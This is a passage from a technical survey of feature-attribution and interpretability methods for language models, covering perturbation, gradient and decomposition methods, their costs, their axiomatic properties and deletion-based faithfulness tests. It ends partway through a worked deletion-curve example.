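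Rescaling can also distort contrastive scores. For integrated gradients and for KernelSHAP, a perturbation-based method, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh scale each output's list of token scores to a Euclidean length of 1 before subtracting. Suppose two tokens score 3 and 4 for "Mary" but only 0.3 and 0.4 for "John". The plain differences are 2.7 and 3.6, which correctly show that both tokens favour "Mary". After rescaling, both lists become 0.6 and 0.8, so the contrastive scores are zero. Two studies that report contrastive integrated gradients may therefore have computed different quantities.

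The choice of output can also matter more for some models than others. On the PyPI page for LXT, the code library for AttnLRP, its developers recommend contrastive explanations for GPT-2 in particular.

### Erasure and Shapley values

The simplest perturbation-based method is erasure, also called leave-one-out:

erasure score of token *i* = *q*(full text) − *q*(text without token *i*).

There are several ways to run the model without a token. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replace the token's vector with zeros. Others delete the token, which moves all later words one position earlier, or leave it in place and stop the attention heads from reading it. Deleting "Mary" from our example leaves "When and John went to the store", so part of the measured effect may come from the broken grammar.

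Erasure also misses evidence that appears twice. If two sentences in a document give the date of a battle, removing either one may leave the model's answer unchanged, in which case both sentences get a score near zero.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by adding the tokens one at a time and averaging over all possible orders:

*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*!) · Σ over all orders of [*q*(tokens before *i*, plus *i*) − *q*(tokens before *i*)].

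The first sentence about the battle gets the credit for the date in the half of the orders where it comes before the second, and it adds nothing in the other half, so the two sentences share the credit equally. The scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output on the empty one.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide up a total difference, but they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

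Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because there are so many subsets of the input. The 14-token "Mary and John" prompt has 16,384 subsets, and a 98-sentence document has about 3 × 10²⁹. KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), estimates the values by running the model on a sample of subsets and fitting a weighted linear formula to the results.

### Learning from many ablations: ContextCite and AT2

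An ablation is a run of the model with part of the input removed. We can fit a simple formula, called a surrogate model, to predict the results of many ablations instead of interpreting each one separately. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a surrogate model to find which sentences of a supplied text led a language model to write a given statement.

ContextCite first removes a random set of sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only computes how probable the original statement would be after the shortened text. The method repeats this with other random sets and converts each probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1 and a straight-line formula can. It then fits

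log-odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d,

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it wasn't. The weights *w*ᵢ are the attribution scores.

In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, so ContextCite adds a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter. Here two did, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A linear formula suits such a case well, but it can't represent cases where two sentences matter only together, or where either one is enough.

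ContextCite has to start again for every new text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this with a method called AT2, which learns from ablations once and then predicts their effects from attention weights:

score of a source = Σ over heads of *θ*ₕ × (weight that head *h* gives to the source).

The weight in brackets is summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the response's tokens. Each head has one coefficient *θ*ₕ, which is the same for every text. To find the coefficients for a model, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry made 32 ablations of each of 2,000 training examples and adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

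This works better than averaging all the heads because some heads are much more informative than others. When a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, one head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances in the report, while two others gave high weights to unrelated words.

AT2 learns its coefficients from the measured effects of perturbations on the output, whereas ALTI uses a proximity rule. Both score a new text using only numbers from the forward pass. AT2's coefficients are averages over many texts, so a head that usually carries important information gets the same coefficient in a text where it carries none. AT2 is fitted by correlation, which doesn't change when all the predictions are multiplied by ten, so its scores rank the sources but don't measure how much the probability would fall.

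### Activation patching and attribution patching

Erasure and its relatives score the input. To score a component by perturbation, researchers change what it computes. Activation patching does this with a pair of matched texts. For the "Mary and John" sentence, the counterfactual input could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on both texts and saves the activations. In a third run, on the original text, the researcher replaces one activation *a*, such as the output of a single head, with its value *a*′ from the counterfactual text, and lets the rest of the model continue from there. The score is the change in the output:

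effect of the patch = *q*(original run with *a*′ in place of *a*) − *q*(original run).

If *q* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", a large negative effect means the head carried information favouring "Mary". Unlike erasure, the patch gives the later layers an activation that the model produces on a normal sentence. But information that is the same in both texts stays in place, so a head that only detects that the next word should be a name may show no effect.

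Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*q*/∂*a*.

Attribution patching has the same form as gradient×input, but uses the counterfactual activation as the baseline instead of zero. One forward pass on each text and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component in the model, because the backward pass computes all the gradients together. We can use the same formula to score a connection between two blocks by multiplying the change in the first block's output by the gradient at the second block's input.

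The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between *a* and *a*′, so it can fail in the same way as gradient×input. The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient over several points between the two texts instead of using a single gradient. Arras and colleagues suggest that LRP-type scores might also do better than gradients at locating important components.

### One function, several answers

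A function with two inputs shows how much these methods can disagree even when each is computed correctly. Let *f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), and let both inputs be 1. We can think of the inputs as two sentences that state the same fact and of *f* as the model's confidence in that fact. Either sentence alone brings the confidence to its maximum. Shrikumar and colleagues used this case to show that gradients and perturbations of a single input both fail once an output has levelled off.

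| Method | Score of each input | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient×input | 0 | Would a slight change in this input change the output? |
| Erasure | 0 | Would the output fall if we removed only this input? |
| Adding the input to a blank text | 1 | Is this input enough by itself? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1/2 | If both inputs grew together from zero, how much of the rise would come from this one? |
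| Shapley values | 1/2 | How much does this input add on average, over all orders? |
| Linear surrogate fitted to all four subsets | 1/2 | How much does this input add on average, if the other is present half the time? |
| ALTI's proximity rule, applied to *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1/2 | How much of the inner sum is this input? |

The two zeros are correct. At (1, 1) the inner sum is 2, well above the point where *f* levels off, so slightly changing or removing one input doesn't affect the output. This is the answer needed by someone deciding whether it is safe to delete a sentence, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know where the model could have found the fact, because it suggests that neither sentence played any part.

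For integrated gradients, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each input scores 1/2. Using only five points would give each input 0.4, and the error would be detectable because the scores would sum to 0.8 instead of 1. The choice of baseline matters even more. With a baseline of (1, 0), which represents a text that already contains the first sentence, both scores would be zero.

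The four methods that give 1/2 agree only by coincidence. If five sentences state the fact instead of two, integrated gradients, Shapley values and the proximity rule give each sentence 1/5. The surrogate gives each 1/16, because a sentence adds something only when the other four are all missing, which happens in one in 16 random ablations. ContextCite samples its ablations in the same way, so it may also give low scores to sentences that state a fact the document repeats often, though its exact scores would differ because it uses log-odds and a penalty.

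The proximity rule differs from the others in a more basic way because it doesn't use *f*. If the next step always returned 0 regardless of the inner sum, the gradient, erasure, integrated gradients, Shapley values and the surrogate would all give zero, but the proximity shares would still be 1/2 each.

LRP's scores depend on how the network computes *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂). At the input (1, 1), if min(1, ·) is a single activation function, LRP passes the full output of 1 back to the sum, and each input gets 1/2. If the network instead computes *f* as 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), the ReLU term is zero, so LRP assigns the whole output to the constant 1 and nothing to the inputs.

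The function also shows when the integrated-gradients version of attribution patching is more accurate than the plain version and when it is less accurate. If the inner sum is an internal activation and (0, 0) is the counterfactual input, patching the sum from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1. Plain attribution patching predicts no change, because the slope at 2 is zero. The integrated-gradients version multiplies the average slope, 1/2, by the change of −2 and correctly predicts −1. If we patch only *x*₁, however, the true effect is 0. Plain attribution patching gets this right, but the integrated-gradients version gives −1/2, because its path changes *x*₂ as well. Using it to approximate single patches would therefore overrate components that have a backup elsewhere in the model, though a researcher looking for every component that carries the information might prefer its answer.

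## What each method costs to run and to implement

An attribution method uses compute, memory and time for each explanation. A researcher also has to write code for each model architecture, choose settings and sometimes design counterfactual inputs.

### Passes, time and memory

The table shows how many passes through the model each method needs to explain one output. The counts for ALTI-Logit, LRP, AttnLRP and the two simple gradient methods come from Arras and colleagues, and the rest follow from how the methods work.

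| Method | Passes for one explanation | What the user has to choose or supply |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 1 forward | threshold |
| ALTI-Logit | 2 forward, the second purpose-built | nothing |
| Gradient norm, gradient×input, LRP, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | nothing |
| Integrated gradients with 50 points | 50 forward, 50 backward | baseline, number of points |
| DeltaTrace | 2 forward, 1 modified backward | which tokens to mask |
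| Erasure on a 1,000-token text | 1,001 forward | how to remove a token |
| ContextCite with 32 ablations | 32 forward | number of ablations, penalty |
| AT2 | 1 forward, after 64,000 ablations in training | training texts |
| Activation patching of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small | 146 forward | counterfactual text |
| Attribution patching of all components | 2 forward, 1 backward | counterfactual text |

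The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time, because some methods do a lot of work outside them. After its single forward pass, information flow routes must measure how close each summand is to its total. For a 1,000-token text in GPT-2 Small, scoring every position would involve about 6 million summands per layer (12 heads × 500,500 pairs of positions). Each summand has 768 entries, so storing one layer's summands at once would take about 18 GB.

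This extra work may explain why information flow routes, which doesn't use gradients, was slower than AttnLRP, which runs a backward pass, in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). On questions with 2,048 tokens of context, information flow routes took 5.10 seconds and AttnLRP took 1.19. At 4,096 tokens, the times were 12.71 and 2.63 seconds.

Computing gradients uses more memory than a forward pass alone, because activations from the forward pass have to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches them. A standard remedy, gradient checkpointing, keeps only some activations and recomputes the others. According to LXT's *Quickstart*, this raises AttnLRP's compute to two forward passes and one backward pass.

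Erasure becomes impractical for long texts because every token adds a pass. Pan and colleagues therefore removed whole sentences when they tested it. They estimate that this typically makes such methods 20 to 50 times faster, but it also gives every word in a sentence the same score.

### Is information flow routes 100 times faster than patching?

Ferrando and Voita say that their method, information flow routes, is about 100 times faster than patching. They compared it with ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for a circuit by patching. On 50 examples of the "Mary and John" task, ACDC took 8 minutes on a single GPU and information flow routes took 5 seconds. ACDC's developers reported the 8 minutes, and Ferrando and Voita did not measure it again, so the two times may come from different hardware.

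Information flow routes also looks faster in this comparison because ACDC is a slow form of patching. Edge attribution patching uses the gradient estimate described earlier to score every connection between components together, so it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of texts. A backward pass usually takes one to two times as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to three or four forward passes. Information flow routes needs one forward pass plus the scoring step, so its advantage over edge attribution patching should be far smaller than 100-fold and could disappear on long texts.

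Edge attribution patching only estimates the results of patching, but that is little reason to prefer information flow routes, which doesn't estimate the effect of an intervention at all.

The saving in the researcher's time is more convincing. Edge attribution patching still requires a counterfactual for every text, and the two texts usually have to match token by token. Information flow routes don't need counterfactuals, so Ferrando and Voita could apply them to 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web text, to study which parts of Llama 2-7B were active for different kinds of words. Writing a suitable counterfactual for each sentence would have taken a lot of work, and for many sentences it isn't clear what the counterfactual should change.

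### How much code the methods need

ALTI's proximity rule fits on one line, but the code also has to split the model's vectors into summands, and the details of the split depend on the architecture. The official ALTI-Logit code first runs the model normally and records the inputs and outputs of its hidden layers. It then runs a second, custom forward pass that combines these records with the attention weights and the layers' learned matrices.

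Ferrando and colleagues had applied this code to the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM model families. To extend it to Llama, Arras and colleagues had to handle attention heads that share keys and values, and a different normalisation step. They decided against adapting it to BERT because BERT's later normalisation step and masked-word predictions would have required "a substantial re-design of the algorithm". Information flow routes relies on a similar split of the attention blocks, so moving it to a new architecture probably takes similar work.

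LRP needs a separate sharing rule for each kind of operation, but it is easier to implement than this suggests. Earlier toolboxes applied the rules by replacing the backward calculation throughout the network. Arras and colleagues instead used the detach() function in PyTorch, the software library that runs most of these models. PyTorch computes gradients automatically, and detach() makes it treat a number as a constant. For standard LRP, the programmer detaches the attention weights and the standard deviation in each normalisation step, and makes a similar change to the activation functions. The model's output stays the same, but PyTorch computes the modified slopes described earlier, so gradient×input gives the LRP scores.

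For AttnLRP, the programmer also has to halve the slopes in each product of two factors *a* and *b*. The code replaces *a* · *b* with

0.5 · *a* · *b* + detach(0.5 · *a* · *b*).

If the weight *a* is 0.5 and the value *b* is 4, each half of the product equals 1 and the result is still 2. PyTorch treats only the first half as depending on *a*, so the slope for the weight is 2 instead of 4. Multiplying this slope by 0.5 gives the weight a score of 1, its correct share under AttnLRP. This version ran 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as the original LXT toolbox on BERT-base, depending on the GPU, and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

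Short code can still contain mistakes. Arras and colleagues report that early implementations of LRP for transformers did not pass credit through the feed-forward blocks. They also mention that the LRP scores of the input tokens should add up to the logit when all the model's learned constants are set to zero, which is a useful check on the code. ALTI's final scores can't be checked this way because the formula rescales them to add up to 1 even if the code is wrong.

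### What the software toolkits support

LXT now recommends the faster method to most users. A single function call modifies the model, and the user then runs ordinary forward and backward passes. LXT's version 2.1 page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists support for Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT and GPT-2. Support for Qwen 3 is experimental because the scores are biased towards the first token. Most of GPT-2's logits are negative, which can reverse the signs of the scores, especially for short prompts. The page also describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific purposes.

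Inseq is a library for explaining models that generate text, and it builds on Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch. Inseq's *Intepretability for Sequence Generation Models* shows how to run integrated gradients on GPT-2 in a few lines of code, with 500 points on the path. ALTI has proved harder to add. In August 2023, *ALTI attribution method* (gsarti, 2023) proposed a change to Inseq that set up the necessary inputs but not the calculation. The method ran without an error message, but every score was zero. The proposal was still open in 2024.

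Ferrando and Voita released the code for information flow routes as part of the LLM Transparency Tool, so other researchers can use the method without writing it from scratch. Pan and colleagues tested both this method and AttnLRP with the original developers' open-source code. But the "ease of implementation" may partly reflect Ferrando's experience of helping to develop ALTI. For someone starting with a standard toolkit and a model it supports, AttnLRP or integrated gradients may well be easier.

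### FlashTrace: scoring a long output in one go

Models that reason before they answer may write thousands of tokens, and a user may want to explain all of them. Information flow routes would have to be traced separately from each token. AttnLRP also needs one backward pass per token, according to *Tracing the Evidence*. Pan and colleagues developed FlashTrace to avoid this repetition. It applies ALTI's proximity rule to the whole output span at once.

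The method takes advantage of the fact that attention adds vectors in a linear way. Within one head, let *α*ᵢⱼ be the weight that position *i* gives to source token *j*, and let *v*ⱼ be the source's vector after multiplication by the head's matrices. The source's total contribution to a span *S* is

Σ *α*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ · Σ *α*ᵢⱼ, summed over the positions *i* in *S*.

The vector *v*ⱼ is the same for every position in the span, so FlashTrace can add up the weights first and multiply the vector by their sum only once. For a span of 5,000 tokens and vectors with 4,096 entries, this reduces the work per source token in each head from about 20 million operations to about 9,000. FlashTrace then measures how close the resulting contribution is to the sum of the total vectors in the span.

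Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace was over 130 times faster than information flow routes, the fastest existing method in that test. With a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token output, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds and information flow routes took more than 38 minutes on a machine with 400 GB of GPU memory. The speedup depends heavily on output length. On the 2,048-token questions mentioned earlier, FlashTrace took 3.58 seconds, only 1.4 times faster than information flow routes and three times slower than AttnLRP.

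Gradient-based methods can also avoid the repetition, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. One backward pass from the sum of several logits therefore gives the same total scores as a separate pass for each. According to LXT, users can explain several tokens together. They need separate passes only to explain each token separately or to rescale each token's scores before averaging them. DeltaTrace also covers a whole response with one backward pass, and Liang and colleagues process attention in small blocks so that the extra memory grows only in proportion to the length of the text. However, DeltaTrace needs a special backward rule for each kind of operation in the model.

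FlashTrace's shortcut can also change the scores, because the proximity rule isn't linear. Suppose a source adds (0.5, 0) to each of two output positions, whose total vectors are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Scored separately, the source has a proximity of 0.5 to the first total and 0 to the second. If we add the positions first, the source contributes (1, 0) to a total of (0, 2), and its proximity is 0. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that opposing vectors could cancel but say they did not see this harm their results.

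The other new part of FlashTrace is recursion, which traces scores that end at the model's own reasoning further back. FlashTrace first scores everything before the answer, then takes the reasoning tokens as a new target, weighted by the scores they just received, and traces those back too. Suppose that 20% of the answer's score goes to the prompt and 80% to the reasoning, and that 30% of the reasoning's own score goes to the prompt. The prompt's total is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Each further step takes about as much compute as a forward pass. Pan and colleagues used one such step in their main experiments, although their deletion scores on one set of reasoning questions were almost the same with no steps as with three.

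Users can also reduce memory use by accepting a longer runtime. Storing the attention weights of every layer for a 2,048-token text in Qwen-3 4B took 1.98 seconds and a peak of 35.4 GiB of GPU memory. Recomputing the weights one layer at a time took 2.81 seconds and 13.4 GiB.

### NormXLogit: a method designed to be simple

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, set out to make a method that would work on many architectures and need only one forward pass. It multiplies two numbers for each token:

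score = length of the token's starting vector × logit computed from the token's final vector.

The first factor relies on earlier evidence that rarer, more informative words tend to have longer starting vectors. For the second, NormXLogit takes the part of the model that converts a final vector into an output and applies it at every position, whereas a sentiment classifier normally applies it at only one. If the final vector at "great" would by itself lead to a "positive" prediction, "great" gets a high score for that prediction.

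Abbasi and colleagues timed NormXLogit and three other methods on BERT with 512-token texts. NormXLogit took 0.36 seconds per text, gradient norm 0.78 and integrated gradients 1.79. DecompX, a contribution-based method for BERT-type models that also splits the feed-forward blocks, took 2.36 seconds. These times include a lot of fixed overhead. When the researchers processed as many texts at once as a 48 GB GPU could hold, gradient norm took 0.0076 seconds per text and NormXLogit 0.0005. NormXLogit could process 750 texts at once, compared with 100 for gradient norm, two for integrated gradients and one for DecompX. The claim that NormXLogit is "up to" 750 times more memory-efficient therefore applies only to the comparison with DecompX.

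NormXLogit did well when Abbasi and colleagues removed the highest-scored tokens, in proportions from 10% to 90%, and averaged the resulting drops in the model's confidence. For Llama 2 on film reviews, the average drop was 0.341 with NormXLogit, 0.256 with randomly chosen tokens and at most 0.236 with the gradient-based methods. For BERT on the same task, NormXLogit reached 0.423, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.367 but well behind DecompX at 0.574.

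NormXLogit did less well when Abbasi and colleagues kept only the highest-scored tokens, a test in which a smaller fall in the model's confidence is better. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2's confidence fell by 0.432 with NormXLogit's choice of tokens and by 0.404 with a random choice. For BERT, the falls were 0.381 and 0.362. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the method finds tokens that matter in context but can't support the prediction alone.

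A more basic problem is that the formula measures what the model would predict from each token's final vector, which may differ from how much the actual output depended on that token. In a model that predicts the next word, the final vector at "Mary" mainly represents what could follow "Mary", so there is little reason to expect it to show how "Mary" affected a prediction ten words later. Abbasi and colleagues tested classifiers, sentence-similarity models and a model that fills in masked words, but not next-word prediction.

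Their own grammar test gives another reason for caution. It checked whether the scores picked out the word that determined the right answer, such as the subject of a verb. The second factor alone did this better when they computed it for the unrelated output "plural" than for the word the model was supposed to predict. The factor may therefore have been detecting which words carried information about grammatical number, whether or not the model used that information to predict the word.

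## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

NormXLogit shows how easily a formula that takes little compute can produce scores unconnected to the model's output. To avoid this, researchers have proposed axioms, which are mathematical properties that a method's scores should have. A method proven to satisfy an axiom does so for every model and text, so no experiments are needed to confirm it.

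### Four axioms

Let *f* be the output to explain, *x* the real input, *x*′ the baseline and *φ*ᵢ(*f*) the score of input *i*. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on these axioms, among others, when they proposed integrated gradients:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, so *φ*₁ + … + *φ*_d = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).
- Linearity: if we combine two models, their scores combine in the same way, so *φ*ᵢ(*af* + *bg*) = *aφ*ᵢ(*f*) + *bφ*ᵢ(*g*).
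- Zero for inputs without effect: if changing input *i* never changes *f*, whatever the other inputs are, then *φ*ᵢ(*f*) = 0.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input also give the same scores.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. Linearity lets us explain the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" by subtracting one set of scores from the other. But we could satisfy both axioms without looking at the model's workings. If a 14-token prompt raises a logit by 7, for example, we could split the increase equally and give every token 0.5. Only the third axiom excludes this rule.

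| Method | Scores add up to | Linear? | Zero for inputs without effect? | Same for equivalent networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | change from baseline | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient×input, erasure | no fixed total | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient norm | no fixed total | no | yes | yes |
| LRP, AttnLRP | logit, apart from credit lost to constants and AttnLRP's softmax | yes, for networks run side by side | no | no |
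| ALTI-Logit | logit, if we include the feed-forward blocks' own terms | yes, for combinations of logits | no | no |
| ALTI | 1 | no | no | no |

The two ways of computing min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) described earlier show that LRP's standard rules are not implementation-invariant, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists them as such. AttnLRP also breaks the third axiom, because its scores depend on how a network groups the factors in a product. Suppose a network computes *x*₄ + (*x*₁*x*₂)*x*₃ − *x*₁(*x*₂*x*₃), and the first three inputs are 2, 3 and 4. The output is always *x*₄, but *x*₁ gets a quarter of the credit for the first product and half for the second, so its score is 6 − 12 = −6.

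However, satisfying an axiom doesn't guarantee useful scores. In an experiment by You and colleagues, two small attention networks without softmax computed the same function of an image but multiplied their matrices in different orders. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, while AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. But the scores' correlation with the effect of erasing each pixel was −0.37 for integrated gradients and close to zero for AttnLRP.

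### ALTI's shares and the output

ALTI satisfies none of the axioms about the model's output, because its formula doesn't use that output. The closest it comes is guaranteeing that a summand gets a share of zero if its vector is all zeros.

Information flow routes score components as well as positions, so the heads' scores should differ between two networks that produce the same outputs using different heads. Implementation invariance may be too strict a test in that case, but ALTI's shares can change even when every head does the same job. In models such as Llama, we can rotate or reflect the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust the learned matrices to match, without changing any attention weight or logit. If we replace each vector (*a*, *b*) among the earlier vectors (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, −1) with (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*)/√2, the ALTI shares change from 2/3, 1/3 and 0 to 3/4, 1/4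 and 0.

This happens because the L1 norm depends on the choice of coordinates. Euclidean length, which Ferrando and colleagues rejected for other reasons, doesn't.

### The impossibility theorem

Even a method that satisfies all four axioms may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP (methods based on Shapley values), can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. The result covers inferences about how the output responds to changes near the actual input, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what a person could change to get a different decision.

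Two functions of a single variable show the problem:

| | *f*(*x*) = *x* | *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| Slope at 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Any complete score at 1, with baseline 0 | 1 | 1 |

With only one input, completeness fixes the score at the total change, which is 1 for both functions. But at *x* = 1, a small increase in *x* raises *f* and lowers *g*, so a person who sees only the score can't tell whether the output would rise or fall.

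"No better than guessing" means that sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, as they would for someone who guessed without seeing the score. Suppose we use the score to decide whether a small increase would raise the output. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when it would, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when it wouldn't. The increase raises the output of *f* but not of *g*. Because both have a score of 1, any rule based on the score must answer "yes" with the same probability for each, so sensitivity and specificity always add up to 1. Always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and answering "yes" at random 70% of the time gives 0.7 and 0.3.

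The same thing happens with more inputs, for example in a model that adds up a separate function of each input. Linearity and the zero rule let us score each function separately, and completeness then makes each score equal to that function's change from the baseline. Any of these functions could behave like *f* or like *g*.

The result also requires the possible models to be varied enough to include such pairs, which is easily true of neural networks. If we knew that the model was linear, we could rule out *g* and work out the slope from the score. The baseline must also lie outside the region we are asking about. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the scores would be 0.1 for *f* and −0.08 for *g*, and their signs would correctly show the direction of the change.

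The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity doesn't guarantee the inference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* incorrectly describes it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but integrated gradients satisfies both. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it proves that misleading cases exist but doesn't show how often trained language models behave like *g*.

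Words can't be changed by small amounts, but they can be replaced, and a word's score doesn't determine what a replacement would do. Suppose "Mary" raises a logit by 1 compared with a blank. "Anna" in the same place might raise it by 2 or lower it by 2, and the score for "Mary" is compatible with either. Nor does a score of zero mean that small changes to an input have no effect. The function 4*x*(1 − *x*) is 0 at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, so a complete method that compares these points gives *x* a score of zero, although the slope at *x* = 1 is −4.

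The scores are still useful for other questions. For both *f* and *g*, the score of 1 is exactly how much the output would fall if *x* went from 1 back to 0. When several inputs interact, a complete method still divides the total difference in output between the text and the baseline among the inputs, but one input's share may differ from the effect of removing that input alone.

### Optimising for the task

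Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the task concretely, after which running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. In the example, one extra run at *x* = 1.1 is enough to distinguish *f* from *g*. The gradient also distinguishes them, and the theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because it isn't a complete attribution method. For a language model, though, a user may care about many possible changes to the input, and testing each one requires many runs, as perturbation-based methods do.

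A related reply is to train the scores for the task. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of components that preserves the model's behaviour when the lower-ranked ones are patched. They give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to this method: its scores aren't complete, because only their order matters, and it directly optimises the task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had suggested. The first reason is weak, since ALTI isn't complete either and a random ranking would also escape the theorem. The second is much stronger, as Arora and colleagues say. But the ranking is only as relevant as the task it was trained on, and it describes a whole dataset rather than a single prediction.

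### What constant attention weights leave out

The axioms don't restrict which parts of the model a method may treat as constant. Ferrando and Voita treat attention weights as "prediction-specific constants", and ALTI, ALTI-Logit and the LRP of Ali and colleagues do the same. The resulting scores can add up exactly but fail to identify the word that determined the answer.

Suppose that a late attention head in the "Mary and John" sentence reads only "Mary" and the first "John". With a weight of 1, "Mary" would add 4 to the difference between the two names' logits, and "John" would subtract 4. The second "John" shifts the head's weights from an even split to 0.75 for "Mary" and 0.25 for the first "John". The head's output is then

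0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 3 − 1 = 2.

With the weights held constant, "Mary" gets a score of 3, the first "John" gets −1 and the second "John" gets 0. These scores add up to the output, 2. But if we replaced the second "John" with a name that left the weights even, the output would fall to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0, so the whole advantage for "Mary" depended on a word that scored 0.

Treating the weights as constant also ignores competition between words. If the head couldn't attend to the first "John", "Mary" would receive all the weight and the output would rise from 2 to 4, but the scores imply a rise to only 3.

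AttnLRP recovers part of the missing effect. It gives half of the credit to the attention weights, and if the inputs to the softmax were 1.1 and 0, about 0.82 would continue backward through the softmax. Half of that, or 0.41, goes to the query, which carries the information about the second "John". This is in the right direction, but far less than the change of 2 that replacing the word would produce.

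Including the softmax can also make scores worse. You et al. compared both versions of LRP with erasure on BERT-base. On short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.52 with constant weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Switching to constant weights helped most in the middle and later layers. One explanation they suggest is that AttnLRP approximates the softmax by its slope at the actual input, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a word.

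These results come from sentiment classification on one model. Sentiment classification may depend less than the name task on one word redirecting attention to another. Erasure is also an imperfect reference because it misses repeated evidence. Still, given these results, we can't assume AttnLRP is more accurate just because it accounts for more of the model.

Information flow routes treats attention weights as constant, which could hide whole components. Suppose an earlier head brings information about the second "John" to the final position, where it changes what the late head attends to. The algorithm ignores this effect on the late head's attention weights and keeps the earlier head only if its output makes up a large enough share of the vector at that position.

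### Choosing a method on theoretical grounds

According to a theorem in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), any method that satisfies all four axioms must be a path method or a weighted average of path methods. A path method adds up the effects of small changes along a route from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients uses the straight line between them, and Shapley values average over all the routes that switch on one feature at a time.

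Sundararajan and colleagues add the requirement that interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal scores. Integrated gradients is the only single-path method that meets this requirement, but Shapley values also meet it. The axioms therefore give no basis for choosing between the two, and they don't specify which baseline to use. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If two methods that satisfy them agree, the agreement may come from the shared axioms, so it is weak evidence that either suits the user's purpose.

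Theory is more decisive when it rules out a method for a particular purpose. Someone who needs scores that divide up a change in a logit can rule out ALTI without running an experiment, and someone studying how one word redirects attention to another can rule out any method that holds attention weights constant. But theory can't establish how large a method's errors are on real models and ordinary text. For example, no axiom requires ALTI's shares to track the output closely, so only experiments can show whether they do in practice.

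## Tests that delete parts of the input

Most tests of faithfulness are deletion tests, which remove the tokens an attribution method scores highest and measure how fast the model's output changes. They work on any text and don't require a known correct answer.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and methods A and B each rank the review's words. The table shows the probability after we remove each method's highest-ranked words.

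| Share of words removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Method B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

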